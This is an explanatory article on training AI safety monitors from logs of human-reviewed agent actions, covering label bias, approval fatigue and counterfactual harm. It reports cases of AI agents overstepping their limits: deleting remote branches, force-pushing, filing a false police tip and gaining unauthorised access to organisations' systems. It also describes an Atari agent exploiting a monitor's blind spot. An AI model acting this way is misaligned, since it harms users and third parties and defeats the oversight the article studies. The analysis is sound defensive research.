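# Safety Monitors Trained on Logs of Human-Reviewed AI Actions: Do They Learn Harm or the Review Policy?

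## Review logs and the monitors trained on them

An AI agent is a system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands or sending messages. Some of those actions do damage, so many deployments check proposed actions before they run. The checker can be a person or a safety monitor, which is a model that scores each proposed action for risk of harm. Logs of earlier human checks are an obvious source of training data for a monitor, because they record what agents proposed and what people decided about it.

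Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, stored on the user's own machine or on a remote server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies. If a person had seen this command first and denied it, the log would hold the request, the command and the denial, and the branches would still exist.

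The person here is the reviewer, a term that also covers a model or a fixed rule that decides whether an action runs. The denial is an intervention, which is any decision that stops or changes a proposed action. An intervention that stops the action entirely is a block. The review policy is the rule or habit by which reviewers decide, written as the probability that they intervene given what they see. If reviewers deny nine out of ten remote deletions, the policy has the value 0.9 for that kind of action.

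A review policy can change while the agent's behaviour stays the same. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55.0%) when they saw a conventional prompt and 29 of 120 (24.2%) when they saw the most informative display. Most of the drop came from the added information. Approvals of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. Two companies whose agents proposed identical actions could therefore end up with quite different logs because one showed its reviewers more information. Habit also affects reviewers' decisions, since people who answer many prompts stop reading them closely.

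### What a log record holds

A complete record has five fields.

| Field | In the branch record |
|---|---|
| Context, x | The request to "clean up old branches", the agent's earlier steps, the state of the repository |
| Proposed action, a | A command that deletes the remote branches matching a pattern |
| Decision, d | 1, an intervention (0 means that the action ran as proposed) |
| What actually ran | Nothing |
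| Outcome, y | 0, no harm, if anyone looked; otherwise blank |

Real logs are seldom complete. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes telemetry that records each permission decision (accept or reject) and its source in one event, and the result of each tool call in another. A rejected call produces no result event. The export also omits the text of the user's request and the command itself unless someone turns them on. With the default settings, a log can therefore show that a user refused a shell command but not which command, which makes the record nearly useless for training.

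The decision field can also be misleading. Claude Code counts a prompt that the user dismissed without answering as a reject. It also denies a call when the request to its automatic classifier fails, for example because of a timeout or a rate limit. Other fields in the log distinguish these cases from deliberate refusals, but anyone who keeps only the accept-or-reject column loses that distinction.

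The action that runs may differ from the one the agent proposed. Claude Code's permission step can rewrite a command's input before letting it through, and agents often try something else when blocked. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent Codex, with a second model as reviewer. In it, 9,280 actions stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent may act freely, and never reached the reviewer. Another 720 needed to leave the sandbox, and the reviewer denied seven of them. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Later outcomes in those four sessions followed from the substitute action, so a record that attaches them to the original proposal pairs them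 with the wrong action.

Logs can also lack context. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs Codex, notes that ordinary security logs mostly show that a process started, a file changed or a program attempted a network connection, so investigators have to work out what the user wanted. For this reason, Codex's own logs can include prompts, approval decisions and tool results. In the branch case, judging the command depends mostly on the user's intent, because the same command would have been unobjectionable if the user had named those remote branches and asked for their deletion.

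The outcome is the hardest field to fill. Claude Code's result event carries a success flag, but the flag only shows that the tool ran without failing, so a command that deleted a colleague's work could still be marked a success. Somebody has to find out whether harm followed, which can take months. On July 18, 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know until Anthropic told them in October, and then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a more serious example. In July, the company searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained unauthorised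 access to real organisations' systems. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the access.

When nobody has observed the outcome, a later judgement often takes its place. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model graded sessions that the company's safety pipeline had already flagged, using a severity scale from 0 to 10 on which deleting rows from a production database scores 7. An alert is weaker evidence than such a grade. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which documents a system that reviews agents' reasoning and actions asynchronously, warns that a flag marks actions for review but does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. A dataset that copies such flags into its outcome column is therefore recording another judgement rather than an observed outcome.

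### How a classifier learns from the records

Logs of agent activity are plentiful. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of coding-agent sessions from developers who opted in, held 11.6 million logged events and 2 million tool calls by September 2026. To train a monitor on such records, a developer chooses the inputs, usually the context x and the proposed action a, and a label z, which is 1 for "risky" and 0 for "fine". The label might be the decision d, the outcome y or a grade that someone assigned afterwards. The model takes each record's inputs and returns a score p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label.

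This penalty has a known optimum. Take a large set of records with the same context and action, and let q be the share of them that carry the label 1. The average penalty for a score p is

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)],

which reaches its minimum at p = q. If reviewers denied 30 of every 100 such deletions and the label is the denial, the best possible score is 0.30, whatever the deletions would have done. Real contexts almost never repeat exactly, so the model has to pool similar ones, but the principle carries over. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the score approaches P(z = 1 | x, a), the probability of the label given the inputs, under the conditions that produced the log. Those conditions include the reviewers, the information on their screens, the agents and tools in use, and whatever rule decided which records to keep. If a company replaces its reviewers with stricter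 ones and retrains, the score for an unchanged action moves.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, trained small monitors for coding agents, partly on SWE-chat data. The monitors read the task, the history so far and the proposed action, then choose whether to allow the action, redirect the agent or pause for a human. GPT-5.5 produced the training labels by judging each decision point using human-written guidelines and evidence of what followed. Human auditors then rejected 25.3% of the proposed interventions. The monitors raised task completion by up to 14% on one benchmark, so labels of this kind can be useful. However, Zhao and colleagues note that each logged decision point shows only the continuation that took place, so the label is an informed judgement rather than a measurement of the difference between allowing and intervening. The training target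 is also task completion, not harm.

Sometimes a developer wants to predict the decision itself. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data they would let an AI assistant share, and built a model that predicted their answers with 85.1% accuracy. Matching the decision is a sensible goal in this case because a person's preference largely determines whether sharing their own data is acceptable, but it doesn't determine whether a command will destroy a colleague's work.

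### Measuring a monitor's errors

A monitor scores each action and blocks those above a threshold that someone has to choose. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode shows this tradeoff, although it works from written instructions and isn't an example of training on logs. Anthropic reports that the classifier's fast first stage blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. After a slower second stage re-examined the actions the first had flagged, the false-positive rate fell to 0.4% and the false-negative rate rose to 17%.

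AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. It does not require choosing a threshold. Suppose two harmful actions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful action scores higher in five of the six pairs of one harmful and one harmless action, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank harmless cases above harmful ones.

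All of these measures depend on labels that mark which cases were harmful, so errors in the labels carry over into the measures. The 17% above comes from 52 real actions, which Anthropic collected from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so to that extent it measures agreement with reviewers. A score could have a high AUROC against denials and a poor one against harm, and an evaluation that contained only denials would not show the difference.

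### Seeing an action run and making it run

In a hypothetical village, the ice on a pond would hold skaters on 60 days of a 100-day winter and give way on the other 40. A warden tests the ice each morning and opens the pond on 50 of the safe days and, by mistake, on one of the unsafe days. The village diary shows 51 days of skating and one accident, a rate of about 2%. If the villagers had skated every day, the rate would have been 40%. The diary is accurate, but its accident rate applies only to the days when the warden let people skate. If the diary also recorded the thickness of the ice each morning, a reader could compare days with equally thick ice, and much of the discrepancy would disappear.

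An agent's log has the same structure, with the reviewer in the warden's place. To keep the two questions apart, write Y(0) for the outcome if the action runs as proposed and nobody intervenes, and Y(1) for the outcome if the reviewer intervenes, with 1 for harm and 0 for no harm in both cases. Every proposed action has both potential outcomes. The log can show only the one that matches the decision: y = Y(0) when d = 0, and y = Y(1) when d = 1. In the branch record the reviewer intervened, so y is Y(1), and Y(0), the fate of the branches had the command run, remains unknown. The quantity that a safety monitor ought to estimate is harm if run,

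P(Y(0) = 1 | x, a).

The log gives a similar quantity, P(y = 1 | x, a, d = 0), which is the rate of harm among similar actions that reviewers allowed. The two quantities are equal only when the reviewers' decision adds no information about danger once x and a are known, as in the diary that included ice thickness.

In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) use this type of notation for agents that handle customer orders and similar tasks, with 0 for running a tool call directly and 1 for reviewing it first. They argue that recorded runs can suggest where intervening might help, but cannot by themselves establish what it would change. They also specify how later decisions are made, because an intervention alters what the agent does next. Harm if run refers to the simplest case, in which nobody intervenes later either.

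### Harm or the review policy

A monitor trained on a review log may learn which actions cause harm or which actions people stopped, depending partly on the label. If the label is the denial, the monitor learns from the branch record to give remote deletions a high score, and would do so even if the reviewer had been wrong to worry. If the label is the recorded outcome, the same record counts as harmless because the branches survived, and training on it lowers the score for remote deletions.

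What a monitor learns also depends on its training inputs. If they leave out whatever made the reviewer suspicious, the monitor has to average over suspicious and innocent versions of the same command. If they include the reviewer's decision, or a trace of it such as a refusal message later in the session, the monitor can predict the label mostly from the intervention rather than the action.

With outcome labels, what a monitor can learn about harm also depends heavily on how well interventions work. A block that always succeeds stops the action, so the log never shows the harm it would have caused. When users click past a warning, the action goes ahead and the log records what happened, which provides much more evidence about the action's effects.

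## Reviewers' decisions used as labels for harm

The simplest way to train a monitor on a review log is to use the reviewer's decision as the label. The monitor then learns to imitate the reviewers, and an action counts as harmful if a reviewer intervened. Whether the monitor is useful for safety depends on how well the reviewers' decisions match the harm the actions would have done.

Reviewers make mistakes, but some kinds of mistake matter much more than others. Let h be harm if run for a given context and action. Suppose that reviewers block a share s of the actions that would cause harm and a share f of those that would not. With enough data, the score of a monitor trained on their decisions approaches

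P(d = 1 | x, a) = s·h + f·(1 − h) = f + (s − f)·h.

If s and f are the same for every kind of action, and s is larger than f, this score rises with h. Careless reviewers narrow the range of scores but don't change their order, so random lapses do fairly little damage with a sensible threshold. If s or f varies between kinds of action, the order can be wrong. Suppose reviewers never block harmless actions, catch 60% of harmful deletions, and catch only 5% of harmful scripts because they can't see what the scripts contain. A deletion with a 50% chance of doing harm then scores 0.30, while a script certain to do harm scores 0.05.

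### An attentive overseer

In an early test of imitation, the reviewers were close to ideal. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games by trial and error and defined one outcome in each game as a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting one's own barriers, and in Road Runner losing a life on the first level. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action about to cause the catastrophe. The researchers stored each game state and proposed action with a label for whether the person had blocked it. They then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to predict that label, and it replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours.

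The agents had no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, whereas agents without oversight had more than ten thousand in each game. In Road Runner, the death rate fell 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that were not in its training data, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone. It had evidently learned where the danger was, not just the first agent's habits.

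The labels were unusually good, with s close to 1 and f close to 0 in the formula. A catastrophe was whatever the overseer found unacceptable, and the overseers were two of the researchers, so nobody could be wrong about what counted as harm. Saunders and colleagues also chose only catastrophes that a player can still avoid at the last moment. The overseer had to notice that the paddle was nearing the bottom and send it upwards, which takes attention but no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to label, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier. A command to delete remote branches can also be stopped at the last moment, but whether it does harm depends on facts that may not be on the reviewer's screen.

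Even these labels contained errors. In Road Runner, an early Blocker worked until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to die in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not detect the danger, so that it could replay the first level for more points. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

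Reviewing actions this closely takes a lot of time. Saunders and colleagues calculated that the Pong labels took roughly four and a half hours, at about 0.8 seconds per observation, 166 observations per catastrophe and 120 catastrophes. An agent that had already learned to avoid the zone would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. Review logs require no separate labeling time because users label the actions in the course of their own work, but those users have other work to do besides watching every frame.

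### Predicting what users will permit

The data-sharing study by Wu and colleagues shows what a monitor can learn from ordinary users. Each participant answered 20 questions about what an imagined assistant could share, choosing between "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" and "never". Five of the questions included data that the task did not need. The researchers' prediction model combined a language model, which received the person's earlier answers, with a method that used answers from people who had responded similarly. It treated "always" and "never" as ground truth and left out the "ask next time" answers.

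The model's overall accuracy was 85.1%, rising to 94.4% when it answered only the 25.9% of requests about which it was most confident. Without the user's history, accuracy was 66.9%, and answers from one to four earlier queries raised it to 77.7%. A rule that always shared would have agreed with users about 69% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 answers in the dataset granted permission. Without history the model did slightly worse than this rule, so the model's advantage over it came from information about the individual user.

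Accuracy here means agreement with users, including their mistakes. Participants shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when the agent presented it as needed. When they judged unneeded data to be unnecessary, they withheld it 62.5% of the time. No participant gave appropriate permissions for every item. A model that reproduced all these answers would be 100% accurate and would share a great deal of unneeded data.

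Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, replaced users' answers with a standard based on what the task needs. In one task, an agent reads a landlord's notice and updates a standing rent order. *Ajar* tests the permission system on that update and on calls the task does not need, such as a payment to an unknown account. It then calculates the share of unneeded calls that the system would allow, counting an irreversible payment 27 times as heavily as a harmless read. Sharma and colleagues tested five systems, including the permission assistant from the data-sharing study and Claude Code's auto mode, and found that the amount of unneeded access they allowed varied widely. Two of them differed by less than 0.009 on this measure, but by 37 percentage points in the share of tasks completed. Need is not the same as harm, since an idle look at the account balance also counts as a call to refuse,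 but this standard does not change when users get tired.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many permission prompts begin to approve them without much scrutiny, which is called approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Perplexity and Anthropic regard it as a core vulnerability of human oversight. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from 93% in its earlier account of auto mode. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

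A monitor that approved everything would agree with 97% of the permission decisions, so raw agreement is almost useless as a measure of a monitor's quality. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are routine and deserve approval. Researchers have to show users dangerous commands to find out how they respond to them.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, the testers blocked only six. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.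 The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, but they were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. The 13.6% is therefore an unreliable estimate of how developers behave in their own repositories. These artificial conditions are less likely to explain the decline within sessions, because they applied to early and late prompts alike.

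Suppose a developer trained a monitor on these decisions and it learned them perfectly. If the testers missed every kind of dangerous command about equally often, each dangerous command would score about 0.136. A monitor that blocks only commands scoring above 0.5 would let all of them through, which is worse than the testers did. A monitor that blocked each command with a probability equal to its score would match the testers and let through 86.4%. A threshold of 0.10 could do much better than either. If reviewers deny about 3% of routine commands, as the Claude Code figures suggest, dangerous commands would score well above routine ones, and the monitor could catch nearly all of them. It would then outperform the testers it imitates, because averaging over a thousand testers removes their individual lapses.

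Session length undermines this result. If the monitor's inputs included the number of earlier prompts, it would give the same dangerous command a score of 0.17 early in a session and 0.05 late in it, so the 0.10 threshold would block the command early and allow it late. Training encourages this because the prompt count helps predict what the testers will do. The monitor would have learned to treat long sessions as safer, although only the testers' attention had changed.

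The monitor can also rank commands incorrectly. Anthropic does not report how often the testers denied harmless commands, but suppose they denied 6% early and 2% late. The monitor would then score a late dangerous command at 0.05 and an early harmless one at 0.06, ranking the dangerous command below the harmless one. If half of each kind came early and half late, the AUROC would be 0.75, even though the monitor would rank every dangerous command above every harmless one within each period. Removing the prompt count from the inputs only partly fixes this, because a monitor that receives the whole transcript can still detect its length.

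This kind of drift also appears in real logs, but its cause is harder to establish there. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Over the same months, approvals of human-written changes in the same repositories declined. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the period. If the code improved, a monitor would be right to learn to approve more of it, but the recorded decisions alone can't show whether the code improved or the reviewers became habituated.

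Fatigue also means that labels for different actions affect one another. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and used up by each escalation, so a system that escalates five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that escalates five. The argument is based on modelling rather than observations of reviewers, but it is consistent with the testers' decline. It implies that many needless prompts also lower the quality of the log's labels for dangerous actions.

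### What approvals and denials mean

Tiredness is only one reason why a reviewer's decision may be weak evidence of whether an action is harmful. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Because 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects, the same command could be labelled differently in the two settings. One interviewee reported reading nothing when they had three hours to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that systems that learn from past decisions should not treat repeated approval as evidence of a stable preference.

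Denials are ambiguous too. One interviewee was wary of deletions and preferred to carry out justified ones personally. The log would then contain a denial of an action that the reviewer thought was right and later performed. The same person once refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and took another route. The interviewee was unsure whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues distinguish refusing a single action from ruling out a whole approach, but both receive a label of 1.

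Many interventions have little to do with danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they intervene while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. These are shares of developers, not interventions, but they suggest that a monitor trained on interventions would partly learn to detect poor work.

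The same survey suggests that conscientious reviewers are hard to identify, which makes it hard to clean up the labels by keeping only theirs. Of the developers surveyed, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%, not significantly lower than the 67% among the rest. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The participants were volunteers reporting on their own habits, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but neither careful code review nor awareness of risk looks like a reliable sign of careful approvals. However, developers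 who looked at line-by-line changes less often approved destructive commands and three other types of action without close review.

Even a careful reviewer can't judge some actions from the prompt alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. This is the damaging kind of error from the formula, where s is low for one particular kind of action. Showing the same prompt to more reviewers would not correct it.

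In 80 of the reports, including some of those 31, actions ran under automatic approval, so nobody had decided on them individually. Automatic approval is common, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. A developer who labels these actions as approved is training on decisions that nobody made. Anthropic's usage data, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites, suggest that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more often. A log that stores only the answers to prompts would omit those interruptions.

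The design of the permission system also changes people's answers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or deleting an old timesheet, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action, and a second decided only the cases that a model referred to them. The third group first wrote rules for which kinds of action the assistant could always take, could never take or had to ask about.

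The first group approved 40.3% of the prompts they saw for the seven excessive actions, the second 46.1% and the third 66.8%. People in the third group saw a prompt only if their own rule was "ask", so their figure leaves out the most restrictive answers. Including their automatic permissions and refusals lowers it to 60.4%, still well above the other two. A person explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group. Yan compared whole designs and cannot say which feature made the difference, though perhaps people who have written rules feel they have already been careful. Identical actions produced different labels, as in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, where more informative prompts reduced unsafe approvals. A monitor trained on one group's decisions would reproduce the effects of that group's interface.

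### Written criteria in place of past approvals

As far as Anthropic describes it, Claude Code's auto mode does the reviewer's job without learning from reviewers' decisions. Its classifier is a general-purpose language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted with written criteria. These include more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage or disabling logs, a few exceptions, and instructions for judging what the user has authorised. Anthropic prompted the fast first stage to lean towards blocking because the second stage can clear actions that the first one flags.

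The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and tool outputs because they may contain planted instructions. The classifier does not check file reads or edits inside the project. User fatigue does not affect the criteria, although users can customise some of them. The people who wrote the criteria may still have overlooked something.

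Human decisions also affect the tests. Anthropic used 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 52 real overeager actions. The full system missed 5.7% of the synthetic attempts. The 17% miss rate on the overeager actions represents only nine misses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Because the 52 actions came from denials and later flags, they exclude dangerous actions that an employee approved and nobody noticed, so the test can't show how the classifier handles the dangers that people tend to overlook. Synthetic attacks fill part of this gap. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted some into real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

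In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the real actions, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. In one case, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, which may have been a reflex given how people answer prompts. Past approvals can therefore mislead a monitor when they appear in its input, even if it was not trained on them.

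Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, designed 128 prompts around this weakness. In each, the user's intent is clear, but the action's target, reach or risk is not. Yan notes that the automated review missed some of the actions that went too far.

### Reasons to use decision labels

Despite these faults, decision labels have advantages. They take almost no extra work to collect, since users produce them while working, and they are available immediately, whereas harm may take months to appear. They also exist for blocked actions, whose outcomes nobody will observe. Perhaps most importantly, they contain information about what the user wants, which people writing criteria in advance can only guess. For example, whether "clean up old branches" includes the remote ones depends on what the user meant, and a denial shows directly that the user didn't mean to include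 them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% of respondents said they were less likely to grant a request that did not match the task. An attentive user's decision is therefore good evidence of authorisation, and many agent actions are acceptable largely because the user authorised them.

Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, built a coding agent around this idea. A small statistical classifier decides when the agent must check in with the developer, and each approval or denial updates it. Its 13 inputs include the size of the change, how much of the system the change could affect, any failed tests, and the number of earlier approvals and denials. For instance, after the developer approves five edits to a utility file, the agent is less likely to check in about that file in later sessions. Fixed prohibitions, such as never writing to a production folder, are separate from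 the classifier, so approvals cannot weaken them.

The approval count is a sensible input for sparing developers unwanted questions. As a guide to harm, it has the same problem as session length, since five careful approvals and five reflexive ones affect the classifier equally. The evaluation of *Hedwig* does not separate the two, because it used synthetic decisions from two imaginary developers, one cautious and one permissive. Over 11 write operations, a language model acting as judge required four check-ins for the cautious developer. *Hedwig* checked in six times and covered all four, while Claude Code with the same preferences written as rules covered two. The judge required no check-ins for the permissive developer, so *Hedwig*'s four counted as errors. The judge had applied each developer's own rules, so the same API change could require a check-in for one developer and not the other,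 regardless of its effect on the software.

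## Recorded harm and harm if run

A developer who distrusts reviewers' decisions can train the monitor on recorded outcomes instead. If a tired reviewer approves a dangerous command, this does less damage to the training data because the log records what the command did. But outcomes are scarcer than decisions. In Wu and colleagues' study of action approval, only 20% of the developers surveyed logged or audited what their agents did. Reviewers also influence the outcomes.

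A hypothetical log of 10,000 actions shows how much this can matter. Of these actions, 1,000 are of a risky kind, such as deleting remote branches, and 40% of them would do harm if they ran. The other 9,000 are routine, and 1% of them would do harm. Reviewers can tell risky actions from routine ones, but they can't tell which actions within each kind would do harm. They intervene on 80% of the risky actions and 2% of the routine ones. Suppose for now that intervening always prevents the harm and that the log records a 0 for every action reviewers stopped.

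Of the 1,000 risky actions, 200 run and 80 of those do harm, so the log records harm for 8% of all risky actions. Of the routine actions, 8,820 run and about 88 of those do harm, which is 0.98% of all routine actions. A monitor whose only input is the kind of action, trained on these outcomes, would give risky actions a score of 0.08, a fifth of the 40% rate at which they do harm when run.

### Four quantities

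The same log contains several different rates, and each answers a different question.

| Quantity | Question | Risky | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of intervening, P(d = 1 ∣ x, a) | How often do reviewers step in? | 80% | 2% |
| Recorded harm given the action, P(y = 1 ∣ x, a) | How often does harm follow with the usual review in place? | 8% | 0.98% |
| Recorded harm given the action and the decision, P(y = 1 ∣ x, a, d) | How often did harm follow when reviewers allowed the action (d = 0), or when they intervened (d = 1)? | 40% if allowed, 0% if not | 1% if allowed, 0% if not |
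| Harm if run, P(Y(0) = 1 ∣ x, a) | How often would harm follow if nobody intervened? | 40% | 1% |

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) calls a model of recorded harm "observational". Such a model estimates the chance of a bad outcome under past decisions, but someone deciding what to do now needs the chance under the decision they are considering.

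In the table, the rate of harm among allowed actions equals harm if run. Coston and colleagues give three conditions for this to hold. The outcome recorded for an allowed action must be its outcome if run, regardless of decisions about other actions. The recorded features must include everything that influenced both the decision and the harm. Every action must also have had some chance of being allowed. The invented log meets all three conditions by construction. With agents, even the first is harder to meet, because blocking one command changes which commands the agent tries next. Coston and colleagues consider that condition reasonable for their own data.

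Harm if run also depends on how much of the context the monitor can see. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a command for deleting and rebuilding a project's compiled files. What it deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. In one workspace the command removes only files that the agent can regenerate, and in another it removes the source code and its history. The paper pairs each of 102 dangerous tasks of this type with a harmless twin that has the same request and command. For a monitor that reads only the request and the command, harm if run is therefore 50% in every task, and training cannot help it tell the twins apart. The paper's approval system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox and reports the effects to a language model, which decides whether to approve it. The model blocked the command in 61.8% of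 the harmless twins without that report and in 1.0% with it.

Medical statisticians must also choose between these two quantities when patients may start a treatment after the prediction. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) used records of 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, some of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, they estimated the risk of dying within ten years at 59–62% if nobody received transplants, and at about 43% if doctors allocated transplants as in recent years. The lower figure corresponds to recorded harm, and is what a patient asking about their prognosis wants to know. Someone deciding whether to treat needs the higher figure, which corresponds to harm if run. Of the 16 models of death on dialysis that the paper discusses, five were published without an explanation of how transplants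 were handled, so readers have to guess which risk they estimate.

They also describe a composite target, which counts either the bad outcome or the treatment as an event. In the invented log, 88% of risky actions and about 3% of routine ones were stopped or caused harm. Anthropic's test set of denied or later-flagged actions is a composite of this type. Composite labels keep blocked actions from counting as harmless, but they reintroduce the reviewers' mistakes into the labels.

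### When interventions predict harm

About 33% of the 980 actions on which reviewers intervened would have done harm if they had run, but none has any recorded harm. Of the other 9,020 actions, 168 (1.9%) do. A monitor that could see little besides the reviewers' decisions would learn to treat an intervention as a sign that the action was safe.

Intervening might only halve the harm, for example if reviewers shorten a list of files to delete instead of refusing, or if the agent does the same damage by another route half the time. Harm would then follow 16.4% of the actions on which reviewers intervened and still 1.9% of the rest, so interventions would predict harm even though each one reduces it.

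The direction depends on two things: how selective the reviewers are and how well their interventions work. Let H₁ be the average harm if run among the actions on which they intervene, H₀ the average among those they leave alone, and e the share of harm that an intervention prevents. Interventions predict harm when

(1 − e)·H₁ > H₀, or equivalently e < 1 − H₀/H₁.

With H₁ at 32.8% and H₀ at 1.9%, the break-even point is about 94%. Interventions that prevent a larger share of harm predict safety, and less effective ones predict harm. The better reviewers are at picking out dangerous actions, the more effective their interventions must be to predict safety. If reviewers chose at random, H₁ and H₀ would be equal, and any intervention that prevented some harm would predict safety. Similarly, a chest drain on an X-ray predicts a collapsed lung because doctors insert drains in patients who need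 them.

Whether the monitor associates interventions with more or less harm also depends on its other inputs. When interventions halve the harm, they reduce its rate from 40% to 20% for risky actions and from 1% to 0.5% for routine ones. A monitor given both the kind of action and the decision would learn that interventions reduce harm. If it had the decision but could not identify the kind of action, it would learn the opposite from the same log, because an intervention would be its best evidence that an action was risky. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

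Most monitors score actions before anyone has decided on them, so it matters more how review changes the ranking of the actions themselves. If reviewers intervene on a share π of some kind of action and its harm if run is h, its recorded harm is

h·(1 − e·π).

The more often and effectively reviewers intervene, the further recorded harm falls below harm if run. The table applies the formula to three versions of the log.

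| | 80% of risky actions stopped, harm always prevented | 99% of risky actions stopped, harm always prevented | Intervention on 80% of risky actions, harm halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded harm, risky | 8% | 0.4% | 24% |
| Recorded harm, routine | 0.98% | 0.98% | 0.99% |
| Recorded harm after an intervention | 0% | 0% | 16.4% |
| Recorded harm without one | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

In the middle column, only ten risky actions run and four of them do harm, so risky actions look safer than routine ones. A monitor trained on those outcomes ranks the two kinds in the wrong order. Its AUROC for harm if run is 0.12, compared with 0.88 for the correct ranking.

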